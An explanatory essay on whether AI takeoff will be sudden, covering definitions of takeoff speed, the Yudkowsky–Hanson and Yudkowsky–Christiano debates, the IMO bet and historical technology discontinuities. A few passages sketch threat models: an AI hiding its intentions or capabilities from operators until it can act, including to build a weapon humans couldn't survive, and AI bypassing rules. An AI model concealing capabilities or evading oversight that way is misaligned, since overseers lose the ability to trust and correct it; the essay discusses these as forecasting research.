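# Will AI takeoff be sudden? The longtermist debate over how to model it, whether it can be seen coming, and what to do about it

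## What is in dispute: speed, smoothness and the meaning of an inflection point

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable and dominates events. People who expect one disagree about its shape. Some expect a sudden break, in which AI goes from mattering little to mattering more than anything else within days or months. Others expect a steep but continuous climb in which no single step stands out. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2008. Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, still debate it.

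### From Good's machine to recursive self-improvement

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

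The argument relies on repetition. As the philosopher Toby Ord spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Good did not specify how much each round adds or how long it takes. If the gains shrink quickly or the rounds take a long time, the chain can continue without an intelligence explosion.

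The usual name for the loop is recursive self-improvement (RSI): AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky used the term narrowly, for self-improvement that enlarges a system's capacity to improve rather than its skill at some task. Ord uses it broadly, for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. In this broad sense RSI has already begun, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems. The stronger claim is that there will be an intelligence explosion, a period in which RSI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that even demonstrated gains over a few generations do not establish sustained acceleration.

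The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, uses an invented example to show how far a useful tool can be from that point. Suppose Google makes search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the feedback loop makes the next improvement arrive only about 1.0005 times as fast.

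Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes several feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training techniques. The other loops run through chip technology and chip production. A software intelligence explosion would need only better algorithms, with no increase in computing hardware.

Longtermists care about the shape of takeoff because they think a few decisions made during the transition could bind everyone who comes after. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes such decisions, for instance over the rights of digital beings or the allocation of resources beyond Earth, as forks in the road that people would have to handle far faster than their institutions allow. A gradual takeoff would leave more time for argument and correction. It might also bring warning shots,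 which are harmful but survivable incidents that show people a danger before it becomes catastrophic. Ord argues that in a steep takeoff, new capabilities could outrun safety research, each model could be so far beyond the last that there are no intermediate systems to learn from, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a gradual takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but that very capable AI would already have upended economies and societies before superhuman systems arrived.

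### Rival definitions

Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. A three-week takeoff fits none of these classes, and neither end point is sharply defined. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, finds the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous".

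In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that avoids the word "intelligence". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. At 3% growth a year, roughly the recent pace, output doubles in about 23 years, while a four-year doubling needs about 19% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval, slow only relative to the faster growth that follows.

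The two definitions cover different stretches of time, so they can classify the same takeoff in opposite ways. Suppose AI that is still weaker than people doubles world output in four years, and the first human-level system then becomes superintelligent over a weekend. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. Or suppose a company spends two years privately moving from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, with little effect on the economy, and then releases it. If output then doubles within a year, the takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, identifies this gap between laboratory and economy as the point where the definitions diverge. It treats the growth of capabilities and their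 diffusion through the economy as separate disputes, and some participants reject GDP as a measure of takeoff altogether.

Capability milestones avoid that problem, but deciding when AI has reached them takes some judgement. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily automate all of them. These milestones depend on what AI could automate, so AI can reach them even if adoption is slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones within AI research itself. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a system that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. The group revisits its takeoff forecasts as evidence comes in, and Kokotajlo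 (2026) announced a tentative plan in *Q1 2026 timelines update* to do so every quarter.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, objects that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth) and "superintelligence" are too vague to serve as milestones. Cotra instead asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires physical automation, so visible signs come earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics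 expect no takeoff at all and think automation would make research modestly faster, or merely keep it from stagnating.

### How fast, how smooth, and who takes off

The classic picture, in which an AI remakes itself overnight in one laboratory, combines answers to separate questions. Takeoff speed is the calendar time between two stated milestones. Smoothness describes the path between them, which is continuous if capability follows a curve that earlier progress suggested and discontinuous if it jumps well above that curve in one step. In the made-up index below, 100 stands for roughly human-level AI and 1,000 for far stronger AI.

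| Year | Path A: quadruples every year | Path B: grows 20% a year, apart from one jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 120 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 144 |
| Time from 100 to 1,000 | about 1.7 years | about 12.6 years |

Path A never leaves its trend, yet it covers the whole takeoff in 20 months. Path B jumps to 100 in year 2, when the trend implied 36, and then takes more than a decade to reach the next milestone. Only a leap from 30 to past 1,000 would be both abrupt and fast. Path A is like the face of Mount Everest as Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*: each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it.

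Another dispute, central in 2008, is about who takes off. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it, partly because people and firms learn from one another and share what they find. The speed and smoothness of takeoff don't settle this. Even a perfectly smooth rise could give control of the world to whoever is six months ahead, if six months of AI progress brings the equivalent of centuries of advances in weapons technology. Power might also stay about as widely spread as before after a sudden breakthrough, if every competitor can copy it within weeks.

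### Why "slow takeoff" misled people

Christiano's label "slow takeoff" caused years of confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that readers take "slow" to mean that takeoff lasts longer or that powerful AI is further away, though it is meant to mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff may well bring powerful AI sooner. If AI at every stage helps to build the next, the help starts early and compounds, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. A smooth takeoff also affects everyone else earlier. In Christiano's slow scenario, weaker AI has already transformed the world by the time human-level systems appear, while in the fast one life can look fairly ordinary right up until they appear.

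One commenter on the LessWrong post recalled people dismissing overnight takeoff as science fiction and preferring Christiano's more sensible-sounding view, although Christiano had likened it to the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed. If that revolution took 150 years, "slow" means 18 months. (Another commenter remembered Christiano expecting something more like five to ten years.)

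The proposed replacements have problems too. "Smooth" and "soft" sound reassuring. "Long" and "short" are easily confused with timelines, which concern how far off powerful AI is. An example from the same thread shows that timelines also vary independently. Suppose that scaling up a known method produces transformative AI at 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> training operations and superintelligence at 10<sup>34</sup>. Both totals are enormous, so both events may be a long way off, but going from the first to the second takes only about a threefold increase, which might take a year. In that case the timeline is long, the curve is smooth and the takeoff is short. Another commenter noted that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to drop the paired terms, name a start and an end, and give the time between them as a number. That seems the best of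 the proposals, and milestone forecasts already work this way.

### What an "inflection point" might be

People who speak of an inflection point in AI usually mean that progress suddenly bends upward. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, uses the phrase in this sense when it lists "no inflection point" alongside "no phase transition" among things that had not appeared. Several quite different curves could be described as bending upward suddenly, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

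A jump is a break in the level of capability, after which the old growth rate may resume, as on Path B. A kink is a break in the growth rate while the level stays continuous, as when something that doubled every year starts to double every three months.

Steady exponential growth contains neither, but it can look as if it does. On a linear plot, a quantity that doubles every year looks almost flat for a long time and then seems to turn a corner. The linear axis creates this corner, and its position depends on where the chart ends. If a chart that stops at 100 is extended to 10,000, the corner appears between six and seven years later. On a logarithmic axis the same growth is a straight line, and a real kink shows up as a change of slope. This is why Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, takes the logarithm of AI time horizons before testing for acceleration. A time horizon is the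 length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, here 50%.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, with the growth rate itself climbing all the way. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Such a curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis, yet there is no date at which the bend occurs. With a handful of noisy measurements it is hard to tell from a kink. (Whether it also heads towards infinity at a finite date depends on the equation behind it.)

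Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the measure. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A smooth change of scale can turn exponential growth into faster-than-exponential growth, or the reverse, though it cannot remove a jump or a sharp kink. A claim that AI progress has gone "super-exponential" therefore means little unless the quantity being measured is specified.

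In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve changes between bending up and bending down. An exponential has none. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its inflection point is where growth begins to slow, which on the standard logistic curve is exactly halfway to the ceiling. For AI, an inflection point in this sense could therefore mean a slowdown rather than a speed-up. FAI's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* recounts one prediction of such a slowdown, by University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that the apparent exponential in time horizons was an S-curve about to level off. On the day their paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential.

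All exponentials eventually become sigmoids, as Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, because every process runs into physical or practical limits, but how high those limits are remains open. Ord sketches an explosion that contains both kinds of "inflection point". Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the growth rate climbs, then settles at a much faster exponential, and finally progress saturates. The upward bend that most people mean by "inflection point" comes near the beginning of this sequence, while the one defined in calculus comes near the end, possibly many orders of magnitude higher up.

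## Conceptual arguments for a sudden break and for a gradual build-up

Most of the general arguments people still make about takeoff go back to Yudkowsky's debates with Hanson in 2008 and Christiano in 2021. Neither debate settled the matter, but they made it much clearer which premises each side needs.

### One system or a whole economy

In 2008 Hanson expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, recounts this view: many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention gives others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. By the end the world is very different, but nobody can name the day it industrialised. Hanson also thought minds were messy and had many parts, which would mean that no single discovery could complete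 one.

Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter far more than many small ones. He thought that once researchers had a human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent. That could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. The rest of the economy would play little part, because the gains would feed back into the system that made them.

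This dispute stems from a disagreement about what sets the pace of research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky illustrated his side with Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubled every year and a half. Minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year and a half of thinking in 47 seconds. He argued that it would be odd if they still took a year and a half to produce the next chip, because the old growth rate reflected how much thought people put into the problem.

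But chips also require experiments, materials and factories, and those don't speed up a millionfold just because the designers do. The thought experiment gives a good reason not to extend today's growth rates past the point where AI does the research, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the new rate or show that AI will reach that point abruptly.

Some of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations have held up poorly. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that arguing with Hanson had made him too conservative about how early AI would generalise. He also acknowledged that many of the interesting results now came from huge amounts of computing. He still thought a small team could overtake far richer laboratories, but no longer considered this the most likely outcome.

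### Why a worse version should come first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a gradual takeoff without relying on brain uploads or messy minds. Its first main premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, since a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make. Its second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. If both premises hold, the strongest systems will arrive in a world that weaker systems have already transformed.

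Christiano's argument for a gradual build-up relies largely on competition. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he reasons, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, and made six months of enormous profits. A company that waited for the better system would lose to a rival that didn't. He reasons in the same way about self-improvement. If some system could make itself superintelligent in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and the intelligence explosion would have started with that earlier system.

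Christiano responds to several arguments for a jump in the same way. One is that AI will become much more useful once it is general enough to learn anything. He replies that designers will then accept general systems that are slow, expensive or not very intelligent, so generality will arrive while AI is still weak. Another is that the jump will come when the last human leaves some process. He expects that humans will be contributing only a little by then, so removing them won't remove a major bottleneck.

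Yudkowsky objected that Christiano takes smooth progress as the default, shows that each argument for a jump falls short of proof, and then returns to the default. Someone could argue the same way with sudden takeoff as the default. The objection is fair, because the default needs evidence of its own. Gradualists draw that evidence mainly from the record of other technologies, in which they find few large jumps.

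Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 conversations, made the point more carefully. He argued that feedback from AI into AI research can produce wild acceleration without any single breakthrough. Someone who also expects an algorithm with an unprecedented leap in performance, just as the acceleration gets going, is predicting a second rare event at the same moment and should assign the combination a lower probability. Rob Bensinger, another participant, wasn't persuaded. He said that whether an algorithm can do human-level science with little compute is a fact about computation, and he couldn't see how the sizes of steamships and bridges bear on it.

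The record offers some evidence that people usually find things through cruder versions, so it supports Christiano's first premise more than his second.

### From technology to effect

According to *MIRI conversations*, a retrospective on the debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server on 14 September 2021 to work through their differences. Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first premise, saying that there is always some precursor if one looks hard enough. He rejected the second premise, because a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. For example, nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and the Wright brothers did not build a slightly slower aeroplane first.

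Thresholds can also come from an AI's circumstances. Suppose an AI wants something its operators would forbid. While it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it expects them to notice and does nothing. Once it can hide everything, it acts. Alexander has a simpler example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it later goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, all of society changes.

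Gradualists answer that "does it fly?" was not the measure that mattered to travellers. Ajeya Cotra, defending this side in the conversations, argued that a new technology begins as a poor prototype and has large effects only after years of investment, as happened between the Wrights' first flight at Kitty Hawk and commercial aviation. Yudkowsky could accept that history and still disagree about where AI stands in it. He thinks AI's equivalent of Kitty Hawk will be the first truly general system, whereas Christiano thinks it happened years ago, with something like AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012.

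MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes the split in similar terms. In its summary, Christiano thinks we essentially have the technology already, in systems such as the language model GPT-3, and only need to scale it up. Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build general AI and that it will probably take people by surprise. We can't settle this from the history of flight, because they disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach general AI.

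How sudden takeoff is also depends on how many people are working on the approach that succeeds. Christiano agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from the well-funded mainstream, because large jumps are easy where few people are trying. He attributed AlphaGo's success at go to a large laboratory taking on a problem that individual programmers used to work on. Yudkowsky thinks investment is rarely dense enough to rule out such jumps, because trillions of dollars could go into AI and someone could still spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

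It is also unclear how to decide whether a field is "crowded". Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but flight was a fairly crowded field if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a gradualist could say that the winning approach came from an uncrowded part of the field. Christiano responds by asking what share of all technological progress comes from such surprises, which he thinks is very small. If so, money and competitors make a jump less likely but don't rule it out. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

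### Was evolution selecting for intelligence?

Human evolution is Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold. Alexander says chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made fairly little difference, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships, and took only about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The equivalent share of the history of AI since the mid-1950s is about one year. Alexander rightly calls this comparison very forced, but a single year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would be too short for a four-year doubling of the economy.

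Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that set humans apart. Chimpanzees' lives hardly depend on doing science or improving each other's inventions. Simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but evolution would have selected for such changes only weakly. AI developers would favour them because they want their systems to be useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because of the strange earlier neglect.

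Whether this reply works depends on the ability in question. Evolution was plainly not selecting for science and engineering beforehand. As Yudkowsky himself stresses, people built nuclear plants with brains that evolution had shaped for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Humans also outperform chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve to perform, but by a much less startling margin. Learning from others is a harder case, because chimpanzees in the wild already depend on some knowledge that they pick up from one another. Selection therefore probably acted on this ability before humans appeared, though perhaps weakly. Evolution always selects for reproductive success, but it can't favor a skill now because it will become useful many generations later.

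So Christiano is right that evolution had not been selecting for the most spectacular part of the leap, but that doesn't mean AI developers will avoid a similar one. A reply in the Alignment Forum discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that there were such changes, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. The question is whether human designers would overlook the equivalent changes to AI.

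Yudkowsky thinks general AI might look like a poor investment until very late. In his analogy, an investor who cares about running speed funds the development of cheetahs. General intelligence doesn't help with speed until there is a great deal of it, and a thousand years ago any cheetah could still outrun any human. The investor therefore keeps paying for better muscles and tendons and never thinks of copying humans, who build cars only very late in their development.

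Christiano thinks this story compares the wrong things. He cares less about when a general AI makes a better robot than about when it can replace the people who design robots. Even a mediocre AI could be enormously valuable for that, and would attract investment to match. Evolution offers no parallel, because early humans' intelligence couldn't be put to work improving other species, for example by breeding faster cheetahs.

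Yudkowsky can still point to humans as proof that a modest change of design can sometimes open up a huge range of abilities at once, since relatively few genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested an even tougher comparison, between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size. Christiano conceded that his reply is a bit weaker there, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. Shulman, though, doubts that the human case shows a fundamental new design. He suggests that larger brains, together with gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture, might explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

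Alexander was persuaded that the comparison with human evolution deserves little weight, which seems right for takeoff speed. Human evolution shows that a large leap is possible, but it is weak evidence about whether a competitive industry would miss the steps leading up to one.

### Chain reactions

Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the physics of a nuclear pile, where each neutron leads, on average, to *k* neutrons in the next generation. The number of neutrons grows if this multiplication factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. After *n* generations, the number has changed by a factor of *k*<sup>*n*</sup>, so two almost identical piles can behave very differently. Over 10,000 generations, a *k* of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a *k* of 1.001 multiplies it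 by about 22,000. Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost-critical pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before.

The arithmetic is correct, but crossing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast. At a *k* of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That is still very fast, because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one round of AI self-improvement took a month, 693 rounds would take 58 years, and even at a *k* of 1.1 a doubling would take seven months. For a takeoff to be sudden, either the rounds must be very short or *k* must quickly climb well above 1. *k* might climb that quickly because a smarter AI, unlike uranium, could raise its own *k*.

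Christiano's own objection is that AI research is already under way. People improve AI every year without much help from it. Total progress is the sum of what humans contribute and what AI contributes, the AI part is growing faster, and the total bends upward noticeably when the two are about equal. He sees no reason why AI should overtake humans only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds, when it could do so at the point where doubling takes a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when the two were equal, and asked what would even go on the vertical axis. (Christiano suggested the amount of computing a fixed task requires, which falls as methods improve.)

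Christiano thinks a hard takeoff is very likely in one scenario, where people are unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research until it is highly capable, and then one day become willing. In that case, the build-up he otherwise expects would not have happened.

### Regulation and hidden progress

Yudkowsky expects AI to add little to economic growth before the world ends, mainly because government rules will limit its use. In 2021 he observed that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it. Flawless machine translation would not abolish the laws against hiring people across borders. Self-driving cars would still need approval, and the world might end a few years before they got it. Modest advances in AI would therefore leave world output on its usual track, until some AI was powerful enough to bypass the rules altogether.

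Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centres. Some governments may obstruct this, but he thought it improbable that all of them would. His picture also doesn't require everyone to adopt AI, since it would be enough for Google and its peers to grow to 10 or 20% of the American economy.

Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against using GDP as an early sign of takeoff, and so against Christiano's own doubling test. It is a much weaker argument against a gradual rise in capability, because rules on selling vaccines or building houses don't stop an AI company from using its own models in its research, where Christiano expects the most important effects.

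An AI might also hide how capable it is. In another of Alexander's examples, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it believes it needs 800 to build a weapon that humans couldn't survive. Its best plan is to hide its abilities for a year. Its capability rises smoothly during that time, but everyone else sees little change before the catastrophe.

### How much they agree on

Both men expect very rapid change once AI can do AI research. Christiano described a possible sequence in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again after six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo expects that settling the dispute completely would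 change AI safety work rather little, since even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view.

Both sides also see a similar danger. Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die whether or not some earlier system is profitable for six months first. Christiano thinks the problem of giving AI the right goals is nearly independent of takeoff speed, although a fast takeoff would make advance preparation more useful. They mainly disagree about how much change weaker AI will bring to the world in the last few years before superhuman AI.

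### The search for a bet

Views this different should imply different predictions, and Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for some. Yudkowsky had said several times that AlphaGo and GPT-3 must have surprised people who thought as Christiano did. Christiano wanted him to make such claims before the events happened, and offered to bet on practically any question about AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it very hard to agree on a bet. Each thought his own view fitted ordinary trends, and Yudkowsky did not want to bet against a measurable trend just because the other side also believed in it. Asked what machine translation would be like in 2024, Christiano predicted real-time translation as good as that of a fairly strong bilingual speaker, built mostly by Google with familiar methods. Yudkowsky answered that boring predictions often do well on his view too. Where they clearly disagreed, the timing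 made a bet impractical. A year of 10% world economic growth would have counted for Christiano, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only once the world was ending.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to making contrasting predictions about Codex, the code-writing system that OpenAI released in 2021. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming. He guessed that Codex's revenue would soon reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. AI's current role in programming is much as Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky had not ruled it out, so it counts only mildly against him.

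In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought a system called EfficientZero was a clear counterexample to gradualism, but he later agreed that Christiano had earned a point. EfficientZero had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while an earlier system, MuZero, had trained on 200 million. A better estimate put the improvement at about four times, rather than the up to 2,000 times that the frame counts might suggest. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of roughly four times and two times. Google DeepMind then published similar results, so the newcomers who built EfficientZero had not pulled far ahead of the big laboratory.

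Christiano later tried to put a number on this kind of evidence. He supposed that people who expect a fast takeoff think general AI systems will earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the explosion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. When revenue reaches $1 billion, which he expected in 2023, that rules out two of the steps, and the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

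Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expected a fast takeoff, replied that his view concerned a kind of AI that didn't yet exist, so it implied nothing about sales of current language models. Christiano responded that if those models transform the world before that kind of AI arrives, the takeoff is slow by definition. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think that the impact of current language models will stop growing at some level, even if they decline to say which.

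The conversations produced one formal bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's record of the terms, puts his probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 at 8% and Yudkowsky's at more than 16%. Christiano wrote that a win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. The two had looked for other clean disagreements that would resolve before "the end of days" and found none.

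Yudkowsky won. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, OpenAI with what it called general-purpose techniques. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a team of three at OpenAI had taken on the project only a few months earlier. By Christiano's scoring, the result is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. But Christiano had warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and people had invested very little in it until then.

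## What past jumps in technology, growth and AI benchmarks show

Christiano and other gradualists treat smooth progress as the default because they see few large jumps in the history of other technologies. The main attempt to check this claim is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues expanded until 2020.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They then looked for data on measures such as the height of the tallest structure or the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

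They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, so it should now be at 610. If an invention takes it to 800 instead, it is 190 units above the trend, and the jump counts as 95 years of progress. When the earlier trend curved upward, they usually compared the jump with exponential growth instead of a straight line. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a century or more "large". A jump means little when the earlier data are sparse or noisy, so they called it "robust" only if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

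*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor. About a third of the trends studied contained at least one such jump. That share is too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps, and they describe it as an upper bound at best.

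### Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic crossing

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years.

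Early atomic bombs may not have improved explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 counting the whole Manhattan Project. The comparison is rough, and it favors conventional bombs because their figure covers only the explosive material. Cost is still the better test of Christiano's argument, because he expects competition to make progress gradual in the things people pay for, and explosive power per kilogram is only one of these.

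People sometimes confuse this jump with the nuclear pile to which Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that the two are unrelated. A pile goes critical abruptly because of a chain reaction, but older explosives relied on chain reactions too. Bombs became thousands of times more powerful because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and no type of reaction falls in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent of that gap in AI, though someone who thinks general intelligence works on different principles from today's systems could reasonably disagree.

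The Atlantic crossing is a better model of how steady progress can produce a jump. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the ocean in 1919. They took around 16 hours and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which put them some 350 years ahead of the trend. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing speed until one had the range to make the trip.

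Grace thinks people could have foreseen the similar jump in 1957, when missiles first became able to cross the ocean. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to travel that far. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked out that the first rocket with enough range would far exceed the old speed record. AI might produce the same pattern if its skill at some job kept growing while it was still too unreliable to use.

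### How the choice of measure makes or removes a jump

The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. For short messages this was a jump of about 2,000 years, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. Naval ships, however, had been growing along an accelerating curve that pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. (It lost money for years, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.)

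Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting the small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits the gradualist view that jumps mostly occur in measures few people care about, although Grace lists the effect of concentrated effort as an open question.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

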